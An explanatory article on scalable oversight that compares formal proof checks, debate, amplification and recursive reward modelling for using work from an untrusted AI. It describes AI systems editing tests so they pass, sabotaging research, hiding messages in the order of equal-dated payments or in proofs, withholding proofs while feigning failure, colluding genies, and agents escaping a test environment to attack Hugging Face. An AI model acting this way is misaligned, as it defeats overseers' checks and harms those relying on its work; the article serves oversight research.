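# Formal proof, debate and amplification as ways to use work from an untrusted AI

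## Why is it hard to use work from an AI that cannot be trusted?

Formal proof, debate and amplification are proposed ways for people to use work from an AI that may be more capable than they are and that they have no reason to trust. They belong to scalable oversight, the study of methods that let people judge or train AI systems on tasks too hard or too long for them to check directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions of the problem. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI models. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. These definitions point to shortages of human time and skill, respectively.

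The shortage of time already shows in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.) Using AI tools, they reached that target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix stayed flat, so the study found no sign that the code got worse, though this measure misses flaws that nobody has found yet. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports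 that the firm StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review code at all, while other companies insist that people stay accountable at every step.

More reviewers would not make up for a lack of skill. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons why a person may be unable to judge a result even with enough time: the material may be very technical (machine code), very complex (a folded protein), or slow to show its effects (a new gene in an ecosystem). *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls some tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy as an example. A person could perhaps judge a policy by watching growth for several years, but that feedback comes far too slowly to learn from.

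An untrusted AI may simply be mistaken, or it may pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. Calling it "untrusted" leaves open which is the case and gives its own assurances no weight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and sabotages that research by producing false results, but takes no position on how likely this is. Milder cases are common. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems often edit tests so that they always pass when their programming training environments are slightly misconfigured. A reader who checks a tenth of the pages has a fair chance of finding a common mistake, but is much less likely to find a deliberate flaw, which needs to appear only once, where the reader is least likely to look.

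### A sorting routine and a memo

Suppose a bank asks an AI to write a short program that sorts its pending payments by due date, and a memo on whether to replace its current program with the new one. The AI is the prover, which makes a claim and tries to convince the verifier of it. The verifier is a person or program, weaker than the prover, that decides whether to accept the claim.

The bank can say exactly what the routine must do. A specification is a statement in a formal language of what a piece of work must satisfy, and here it needs two conditions, which must hold for every finite list of payments $L$ and the list $R$ that the routine returns:

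- Order: if $i < j$, then $\mathrm{due}(R_i) \le \mathrm{due}(R_j)$.
- Contents: every payment occurs in $R$ exactly as many times as in $L$.

The condition on contents is easy to forget. Without it, a routine that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is in order. Even with both conditions, a routine could meet the specification and still put payments due on the same day in either order, run slowly, or send a copy of the list to an outside address. If the bank cares about these things, it has to add conditions that cover them.

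Nobody knows how to write such a statement for the memo. Whether the bank should switch depends on how often the old routine fails, what the change would cost, and how much disruption the bank is willing to risk. Those are a fact, a forecast and a value judgement, and the memo's author has to weigh them together. The memo also has to meet requirements that nobody thought to state. For example, Li and colleagues say that an AI agent doing social science should not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build its paper on the most surprising one. The memo's author could do the same with speed tests, running forty and reporting only the three in which the new routine wins, and every sentence in the memo would still be true.

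### When checking is easier than producing

Most hopes of overseeing a more capable AI start from the observation that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A Sudoku can take an hour to fill in, but checking it only requires looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, the class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Leike and colleagues use the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, and Leike and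 colleagues take this as support for their working assumption that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

The belief about NP implies nothing about work outside NP, because NP contains only problems whose positive answers are easy to check. Producing is sometimes easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives everyday examples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a new diet takes a sentence, but testing it takes years.

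The bank's staff can check one sorted list by reading down it once and comparing its contents with the original. Checking the sorting routine itself is harder, because they need to know that it will sort every list it could ever receive, and tests cannot establish that. Twenty payments with different due dates can arrive in about 2.4 quintillion orders. A routine that silently dropped payments to one particular account on one particular day would pass any ordinary set of tests. A formal proof covers every list at once, and a program can check it step by step however long it took to find. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof hundreds of pages long. The machine checks the proof, and a person has to check only that the formal statement means what it should.

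Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases beforehand. Writing a specification is another example. For the memo, the most obvious preparation would be to work out independently whether the bank should switch, which is the work the bank wanted to avoid.

It helps that the bank asked for a memo and not a bare answer. Leike and colleagues concede that evaluating a yes-or-no output is no easier than producing it, but reply that evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. A manager can also send back any memo that is not plainly right, so she does not need to be able to judge every memo that anyone could write. This is a reasonable answer to the halting example, since a customer who wants a program that stops can insist on one that obviously does. It is less reassuring against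 an AI with other aims, because such an AI can try to write a memo that looks plainly right to this manager, whether or not it is. Much then depends on whether people can recognise a flaw once somebody has pointed it out. They usually can with a security hole in software, because whoever found it can prove it by breaking in. A flaw in a memo can't be demonstrated that way, and an objection may be as hard to judge as the memo was.

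### What a check should guarantee, and four ways to build one

A good verifier is both sound and complete. Soundness means that it rejects false claims, always or with high probability. Completeness means that an honest prover can get true claims accepted. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. If the bank demands a formal proof and the AI writes a correct routine but cannot find the proof, the bank loses a good routine, which is a failure of completeness in practice. If the bank accepts a routine that loses payments, either soundness has failed or the specification was wrong.

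A guarantee that holds only with high probability can be enough, because a verifier can often repeat a check. If one run catches a false claim one time in four, twenty independent runs all miss it only about 0.3% of the time. The calculation requires independence, so asking the same confused person twenty times gains nothing.

Four schemes try to give people a check of this kind:

- *Proof-gated acceptance.* The AI delivers its work with a formal proof that the work meets a specification, and people use the work only if a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only when every step follows from fixed rules, accepts it. People have to understand the specification and may ignore the proof.
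- *Debate.* Two AIs argue against each other in short statements, and a judge, who is a person or a model standing in for one, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, rest the proposal on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.
- *Amplification.* A person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, giving these to copies of the current AI and combining the replies. Developers train a new AI to imitate the combined answer and then repeat the process with the new AI as the assistant.
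- *Recursive reward modelling.* Developers train a model to predict people's judgements of an AI's work and use its scores as the reward in training. The resulting AI then helps people to judge the work of the next one, which takes on a broader task.

Amplification, recursive reward modelling and many forms of debate depend on recursive decomposition, which means repeatedly breaking a task into smaller ones until someone can judge each piece directly.

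### Accepting an output and rewarding a model

People use checks on AI work for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to decide whether to use a particular output, such as whether the bank should run this routine on its payments. The other is to supply the reward signal in training, where developers score many outputs and adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. Proof-gated acceptance serves the first purpose by definition, while the founding papers on the other three schemes proposed them for training. Irving and colleagues note that nobody needs to run the debate after training, since the AI can simply give its answer.

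The two purposes tolerate different errors. Paul Christiano's post on *low stakes alignment* describes when a good training signal is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that does what people want, within the order of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the largest possible loss from a single decision, $k$ is the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining catches up, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Researchers can prove such a bound only for learning problems simpler than those involving neural networks, but Christiano offers a heuristic argument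 that something similar holds for neural networks. He also warns that an AI can still do harm when stakes are low, since a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small steps that nobody understands.

Buhl and colleagues base their case for debate on this idea. They argue that training by debate could keep the share of bad outputs below some small fraction, provided, among other things, that the model does not deliberately underperform in training. They choose a setting that can tolerate that fraction. Their AI does research in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours at a time, after which the developers reset the machines. They exclude questions that involve value judgements. Even so, they do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

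The bank, by contrast, needs to know whether this particular routine is sound, because the routine will handle every payment if the bank puts it into service. Knowing that 99% of the AI's routines are sound is not enough, because this one could be among the 1% that are not. A check used to decide on a single output therefore has to be right about that output.

Training an AI on a judge's decisions adds a danger, because the AI can learn to exploit the judge's errors. A small bias towards confident prose does limited harm in one decision, but as part of a reward signal it teaches the model to write confident prose. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that where AI exceeds people's ability to evaluate it, their feedback can reward work that only looks good. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new AI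 against it. The AI's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed. Even with an accurate signal, a model may still behave badly on inputs unlike those it saw in training, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats getting the signal and training on it as separate steps.

The same proof checker used to protect the bank's payment system can also score millions of attempted proofs in training. Wei argues that AI progresses fastest on tasks where checking is quick and objective and takes few resources. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or related methods in production. Li and colleagues do mention a similar method in large-scale training for mathematics, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the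 criticism.

If the bank used a debate to decide about its one memo, it would need a stronger guarantee than a developer needs for training. Li and colleagues draw this distinction between their debate protocol and an earlier one. The earlier protocol guarantees, under certain conditions, that the debaters will be honest on all but a small fraction of questions, which suits a reward signal. Theirs guarantees, for the same class of problems, that honesty wins on each question. Their proof models human judgement as a black box that always returns the same answer to the same question, and a committee reading a memo may not behave like that.

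## How does a proof check let people use an untrusted AI's work?

Proof-gated acceptance takes four steps. For the bank's sorting routine they would go roughly like this:

1. A person at the bank writes the specification, or reads and approves one that an AI drafted.
2. The AI returns a routine, together with a formal proof that the routine meets the specification.
3. The kernel checks the proof. Every step has to be an axiom, a definition or something that follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. The conclusion has to be the approved specification, applied to this very routine.
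4. If every step passes, the bank uses the routine. If any step fails, the bank throws the routine away or asks for another attempt.

A flawless proof of an easier statement is useless to the bank, so the bank can't let the AI supply the statement along with the proof. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, designed an earlier form of this procedure for running programs from strangers. The producer uses the program to calculate the statement it has to prove, and the recipient calculates the statement by the same method to know what the proof must prove.

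A finite proof can use induction to cover every list the bank will ever receive, without checking the lists one by one. Suppose the routine inserts each payment in turn into an output list, just before the first payment there that is due later, or at the end if there is none. The proof shows that after $k$ insertions, the output is in order and contains exactly the first $k$ payments. This holds at $k = 0$ because the output is empty. If it holds at $k$, it holds at $k+1$, because everything before the new payment is due no later than it, everything after is due later, and the list has gained exactly one payment. By induction, it holds after the last payment is inserted. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the same structure for proofs that a program is safe. Such a proof needs a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the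 bad outcome.

### Why the AI's motives do not affect an accepted proof

The kernel's verdict depends only on the statement and proof it is given, so a loyal AI and a hostile one get the same verdict if they submit the same text. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) say in *Provably Safe Systems* that people can validate a proof "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that generated it. Kang and Kim make the point by separating a proposer, which may be guessing, from a verifier, which checks each candidate by calculation, so a lucky guess that passes is as good a proof as any other.

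People more often decide whether to run a program based on who wrote it, which a digital signature can verify. Necula considered this weak protection, because even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. His scheme also handles tampering, since most changes to the program or its proof make the check fail, and any altered program that still passes is safe too.

The AI's motives still matter for everything except the validity of an accepted proof. A hostile AI chooses which routine to write and whether to submit a proof at all. It can also look for a bug that makes the kernel accept a false proof, and testers found bugs of this kind in the proof assistant Lean in 2026. Proponents therefore want a small kernel written by people. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal system for mathematics, that has 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional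 to the length of the proof. They would let AI write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that people then need to understand only the checker's simple code, however complicated the AI's system or its proof may be. But people also have to understand the specification, which is often harder to get right than the checker.

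### Tightening the sorting specification

A kernel gives no protection against a weak specification. If the specification for a sorting routine required the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, the kernel would correctly accept a proof for a routine that always returns an empty list. That proof is much shorter than the one for a real sorting routine, so an AI looking for the easiest way to pass would probably find it first.

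A natural fix is to require the output to have as many payments as the input. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) recommends that test for checking the result of a complicated sort, because comparing the full contents takes too much computation. The test is a sensible guard against accidents, but a routine that returned the earliest payment the right number of times would pass it. The guide also suggests a fingerprint that is quick to compute. Each item is run through a hash function, which turns it into a number, and the numbers are combined in a way that ignores their order. But two different lists can have the same fingerprint, and a hostile author has a reason to look for such a pair. The kernel checks a proof only once, before the routine goes into service, so the bank can require the contents to match exactly every time.

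Even the full condition on contents leaves gaps. The bank's original specification covers only lists that the routine returns, so a routine that never finishes would satisfy it. The table adds one condition at a time and gives a bad routine that still passes.

| The specification now requires | A bad routine that still meets it |
|---|---|
| Output in order | Returns an empty list |
| The same number of payments as the input | Returns the earliest payment again and again |
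| Every payment exactly as often as in the input | Never finishes |
| An answer within a set number of steps | Arranges payments due on the same day to carry a message |
| Payments due on the same day stay in their original order | Sorts correctly and sends a copy to an outside address |

By the last row, the input completely determines the output. The insertion routine above already keeps payments due on the same day in their original order, so that extra condition adds almost no work for an honest author. The remaining danger is in what the routine does besides returning a list. To rule that out, the bank has to describe the machine the routine runs on and state which actions the routine must not take.

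### From mobile code to scalable formal oversight

Necula was working on a problem in operating systems, not AI. Some tasks run faster if the operating system lets outside programs run in its core, but a faulty program there can corrupt the whole system. In his scheme, the recipient of a program publishes a safety policy that lists the operations the program may perform, the conditions under which it may perform them, and what must be true when it starts and stops. The producer proves that the program obeys the policy. The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the program as often as it likes without further checks. In early experiments with filters for network traffic, loading a filter and checking its proof took one to three milliseconds.

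The properties were modest. One of Necula's examples is a hand-written machine-level function that adds up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only memory it is allowed to read and returns an integer. A function that returned the wrong total could have the same guarantee. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that this was practical because type and memory safety are simple enough for a compiler to establish by itself, and the producer can send just enough hints for the recipient to rebuild the proof with little computation. Java does something similar when it checks a program's types before running it.

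Necula's recipient has to trust the proof checker and the policy. *Keel* (2026) describes later attempts to reduce what must be trusted. Researchers working on "foundational" proof-carrying code stopped taking the checker and the rules of the safety logic on trust. The ExoBPF project tried to bring proofs to eBPF, the facility that runs small outside programs inside the core of Linux, but its proofs were very large and the project disbanded. Two later systems for eBPF proofs require trust in both their proof rules and the checker in the operating system, and Keel replaces that checker with a formally verified one. Nearly thirty years after Necula's paper, researchers are still working out how to do this for small programs with narrow safety properties.

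Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to everything a powerful AI does. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They expect AI to take over all of these except the specification, which they want people to keep writing, with AI helping to spot missing requirements. Hardware would then run only programs that come with a proof. They are optimistic because AI has become better at finding proofs, which used to take the most work.

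Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI, but their reasoning here is weaker. Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AI may well find it. This is right in principle for a finite machine that someone has described completely, because if the property holds, a list of every state the machine can reach would prove it. But Kang and Kim point out that a machine with $n$ bits of memory has up to $2^n$ states, far too many to list. People will usually face a system whose safety nobody has proved yet, and such a system may be safe. The argument gives a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every other kind of evidence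 fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues called the wider family of proposals "guaranteed safe AI". Such a system has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which guarantees that the AI meets the specification according to the model. In one of their examples, an AI translates a program into another programming language. The specification requires the new program to do what the old one did and to lack certain kinds of security holes. The world model covers which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

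This framework adds a world model to the bank's procedure. Without one, Dalrymple and colleagues note, people can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, which is nearly enough for a sorting routine but not for a household robot that must not hurt anyone. The guarantee can also be a probability. If the model has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proven property holds over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% over a thousand steps, so a proof about a long period of real-world activity needs an extremely good model. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was made or whether anyone understands its inner workings.

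The most recent name for this approach is "scalable formal oversight". Von Hippel (2026), in *Proofs, Not Prayers*, explains it to lay readers with the example of a calculator app. The user asks an AI for the app and for a proof that it has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviours, then gives the proof to a theorem prover. He also includes monitors that enforce rules on an AI's actions while it works. He prefers this approach to training models to refuse bad requests, because a criminal who wants to break into a bank can claim to be auditing it. He concedes that it costs more than having no safety system, and that it won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, which is one of many tasks that are hard to specify.

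### What an accepted proof establishes

If the kernel accepts the proof, the bank wants to conclude that its computer will put its payments in order. Kang and Kim list four conditions that this conclusion needs and that the proof itself can't establish:

- *The verifier is sound.* It accepts only real proofs in the theory it implements.
- *The theory is consistent.* Its axioms and rules never allow anyone to prove both a statement and its negation.
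- *The definitions are adequate.* "In order" and "the same payments" mean in the formal language what the bank means by them.
- *The schema is adequate.* The schema is Kang and Kim's word for what links the symbols in the mathematical model to things in the deployed system, such as its real inputs and outputs.

Consistency is enough to guarantee that a proved claim like the bank's is true, although a consistent theory can still prove false statements of other kinds. Once the specification includes a limit on the number of steps, the claim has the form "every list passes a test that ends after a finite calculation". Suppose that the theory proves this claim and that the claim is false. Then some list $L_0$ fails the test, and the theory can prove that it fails by writing out the calculation. The theory therefore proves both that every list passes and that $L_0$ does not, so it is inconsistent.

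A theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem), so the bank has to assume that the theory is consistent. This is still better than relying on a new assumption about every routine it receives, which it would have to do without proofs. All proofs in the theory share the one assumption, and logicians have examined it for a century.

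People have to judge whether the definitions and schema are right. For example, the formal routine might sort abstract dates, while the bank's data feed writes 3 April in a form that the computer reads as 4 March. The proof would be valid, but the bank would pay some bills in the wrong order.

Kang and Kim give a more serious example from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left through a registry, a service for fetching software packages. Earlier tests of the environment had assumed that the registry could only supply packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment secure. Kang and Kim observe that a security proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. A theorem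 about prime numbers has no such gap between a model and the real system it describes, because the theorem is about the numbers themselves.

### Choosing among correct answers

Even if all four conditions hold, a hostile AI can still choose which correct answer to hand over. A routine that meets the conditions on order and contents could use the arrangement of twenty payments due on the same day to pass about 61 bits of information, or seven characters of text, to anyone who sees the list. The bank can prevent this by fixing the order of such payments, but for most valuable work nobody can specify the answer so tightly. For example, many molecules might meet every stated requirement for a drug, and the AI would choose which of them to propose.

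Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the founding paper on amplification, tried to remove this choice in a 2010 post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* He imagines a genie, far more intelligent than all human scientists together, that wants to destroy civilisation. It sits in a bottle and can speak only through a filter that its owner controls. The owner can destroy it or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect people. It wants release more than anything else. The owner can easily get new genies, and would like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers.

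If the filter lets through any valid proof, the genie can write one that also contains an encoded threat or manipulation. Christiano's filter therefore reports only whether it received a valid proof, and always after exactly ten minutes, so that the genie can't send a message through the timing either. The genie can't produce a false "yes" because the filter checks the proof, but it can produce a false "no" by withholding a proof it could have given. The owner destroys the genie if it does this.

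The owner can rebuild a whole proof from these single answers. The owner asks one genie for a proof of length 1, the next for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks whether any proof of that length begins with 0, and continues one binary digit at a time. The result is the shortest proof the genies could find and, among those of equal length, the first in alphabetical order.

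This takes about two questions per digit, and Christiano sketches a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. It finds the proof's length by repeated halving, then adds random constraints that each rule out about half of the remaining proofs, until only one is left. The last genie can then send that proof in full, since no other message would pass the check. Christiano argues that with either method, no genie picks the answer. A typical answer could still be dangerous (perhaps most cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity), but a hostile mind would not have chosen it for being dangerous.

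The scheme depends on each genie handing over a proof whenever it has one. Several commenters replied that the genies could coordinate without communicating, because each can predict that the others reason as it does. If they all hold back every proof except the first one that contains a harmful message, the owner's search passes over the innocent proofs and ends at the harmful one. Christiano answered that a genie that holds back is destroyed and that nothing the others do afterwards can make up for it, provided that its goals are of the right kind, such as caring only about whether someone presses its reward button before its punishment button. The critics doubted that anyone could count on such goals. A genie that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment. One commenter later suggested that the genies might commit to cooperating before any of them knew which would be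 punished for it.

Christiano withdrew the proposal in stages. He first added a note that the argument needed a way to prove that a rational agent will act in a certain way, and that nobody had one. For example, an AI might leave its reward button alone because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the real button depended on its restraint. In a second note he wrote, "This scheme doesn't work at all". He later commented that he had not defined the problem well enough for it to make sense.

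Christiano's scheme failed because of its incentives, and the objections in the discussion did not refute the filter. One commenter argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes every such filter hackable. Christiano and others replied that the theorem limits programs that search for proofs, while a checker only reads the proof it is given and rejects it if a step is wrong. The bank's condition on payments due on the same day is safer than Christiano's scheme because it removes a choice from the AI without assuming anything about what the AI wants.

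The risk also depends on whether people need to read the proof. If the bank only wants to know that its routine meets the specification, nobody has to read the proof, and a message hidden in it reaches no one. But mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for its ideas, as a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out, so they would have to read it and could be exposed to a hidden message.

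### Withheld proofs

An AI can also withhold a proof that it has or could find. A result by Kang and Kim explains why this is hard to detect. For any program that proposes candidate proofs and any rule for when to give up, there are infinitely many provable statements on which the search gives up without a proof. A better AI can prove more statements, but its failure to find a proof never shows that none exists. Since even an honest AI will sometimes return nothing, a dishonest one can withhold a proof and appear to have failed honestly.

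The owner in Christiano's story dealt with this by destroying every genie that failed, including the one asked for a one-digit proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Developers could do something similar in training by rewarding only success. This gives a model a reason to try, but developers still can't tell whether a model that failed was trying.

If the AI delivers no proof, the bank keeps its old routine, but an AI that withholds proofs selectively can influence which new routine the bank gets. Suppose it can write two routines that both meet the specification, and one takes slightly longer when a payment is large, so that an outsider who times it could learn something about the amounts. The AI submits that routine with a proof and reports that it could not find a proof for the other. The submitted proof is valid, and the AI's reported failure looks like ordinary difficulty.

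The bank could ask a different AI for the missing proof, which helps only if the two AIs have different aims. It could also ask for either a proof that a given routine is correct or a list that the routine gets wrong. Every faulty routine has such a list, and the bank can confirm the fault by running the routine on it. If the AI returns neither, the kernel has nothing to check, and the bank has to decide whether the AI was unable or unwilling to provide one.

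## How do debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling work?

The bank can't write a specification for its memo, so a kernel has nothing to check, and a person has to judge what the memo says. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling try to break that job into pieces small enough for a person to judge, and leave the rest to AI. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as closely related to amplification and "factored cognition", in which a person splits a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. The three methods differ mainly in who splits the task and how many of the pieces anyone looks at.

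### Debate

Irving and colleagues reach debate by a series of steps. A person who can't produce a good answer may still recognise one. If the answer could have a flaw that is too subtle for her, a second AI can point it out. But the second AI may be wrong about the flaw, so the first needs a chance to reply, and the reply may be flawed too. Continuing like this leads to a debate, which in its simplest form works as follows:

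1. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The game is zero-sum, so neither AI can gain by helping the other.

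Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. This keeps them evenly matched. A much stronger Alice might get away with lies that Bob can't refute. Developers could also let each copy see the other's internal computations. Irving and colleagues expect this would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

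"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge likes Bali, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. Neither side lists every argument about beaches and weather. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

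All the possible arguments and replies form a tree far too large for anyone to read. The debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each chooses the statements that help its case most, so the outcome on this path is evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go between two professionals. An amateur can't assess the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

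One path is enough only if a debater can win by exposing a single flaw in the other's case. Human debating competitions, by contrast, penalise speakers who leave arguments unanswered. The single-flaw rule is awkward when a case rests on several pieces of weak evidence, because any one of them is easy to attack. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

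Debate can be adapted to answers that are too long for the judge to read, such as a hundred-page report. The debaters state their full answers at the start and then show the judge short extracts. This works only if the extracts are genuine, because debate can't usefully settle a fact that stays hidden, such as how a concealed coin landed. When there are too few human judges, developers can train a model to predict human verdicts. This model can be weaker than the debaters, provided that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

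The UK AI Security Institute, which wants to use debate to train honest AI, says developers would have to show two things. The game must reward correct answers when the AIs play it well, and the training must actually produce AIs that play it well. The hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one concerns only the first requirement, so training can go wrong even if it is true. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both copies learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a copy that starts lying again. Keeping older opponents in the training pool sometimes prevents such cycles. A reward that depends only on winning also gives a debater who is behind a reason to gamble on a misleading argument, as a losing Go player might start a large fight. Asking the judge for a score between −1 and 1 would discourage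 gambles that make the expected result worse.

Later papers have modified debate. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) applies self-play to language models. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and has a single AI convince the verifier.

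### Single critics and cross-examination

In a simpler scheme, one AI answers a question, another writes a critique, and a person judges the answer with the help of the critique. The textbook chapter *Debate* describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to point out specific errors in an answer to a question, usually code. The AI that wrote the answer can't reply, so the person has to decide whether each objection is real, and critics sometimes invent flaws. The chapter also describes a gap between recognising a poor answer and explaining what is wrong with it. A critic with a large gap may correctly identify a bad answer and still be of little use to the judge.

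Cross-examination is an extra move for a full debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. One problem is that a dishonest debater can use a vague word and settle its meaning only after hearing the objection. Suppose Alice claims that the bank's old program fails "regularly". If Bob shows that it ran for two months without trouble, she says she meant every quarter. If he shows that the last quarter went well, she says she meant that failures follow a pattern. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice, taken from the moment she made the claim, how many failures there were last year. The copy has to answer without knowing which meaning will help, and the judge holds Alice to its answer.

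### Amplification

Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the person, $X$ for the current AI and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working with several copies of the AI. Given a question $Q$, $H$ asks a copy a first subquestion and uses its answer to choose the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ writes an answer to $Q$. Leike and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. The subquestions are how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage. Multiplying the three answers gives an estimate.

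In training, four processes run at the same time:

1. $H$ answers sample questions with the help of $X$, and the system records every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to predict what $H$ would ask and conclude.
3. $H'$ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with copies of $X$.
4. $X$ learns to give the answers from the third process directly, without asking any subquestions.

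At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ gets no useful help and can answer only simple questions. $X$ learns to imitate those answers. $H$ can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and $X$ learns to answer the harder ones in a single step. Each round adds only one level of splitting. $H$ and the copies of $X$ don't have to work together efficiently. Christiano and colleagues say that if ten copies do 10% better than one, $X$ can still learn from them. The method needs a training set that covers the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, and in a realistic setting the developers would have to build it.

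If every imitation were perfect and the rounds never ended, $X$ would answer as $H$ would after consulting copies of $H$, each of which could consult further copies. This ideal is known as HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano and colleagues describe their aim as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. Nobody knows whether such a team could match the best AI systems, or whether its answers would still reflect $H$'s judgement.

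The training uses no outside measure of a good answer, so $X$ learns what $H$ values only through how $H$ splits questions and combines the replies. The finished model need not reason as the tree did, because it learned only to produce the same answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore combines amplification with oversight during training, in which the person inspects the model itself with help from copies of it.

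### Recursive reward modelling

In reward modelling, an AI's reward comes from a model that predicts people's judgements. Leike and colleagues make this recursive. They train an agent $A_1$ on tasks that people can judge unaided. Each agent $A_{k-1}$ then helps people evaluate the work of the next agent, $A_k$.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" uses an agent that writes fantasy novels as its main example of recursive reward modelling. Someone would have to read a whole novel to give one reward, so a second agent helps by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can train the second agent with their own feedback. Similarly, an agent that writes research papers could learn from reviews that another agent helps to produce.

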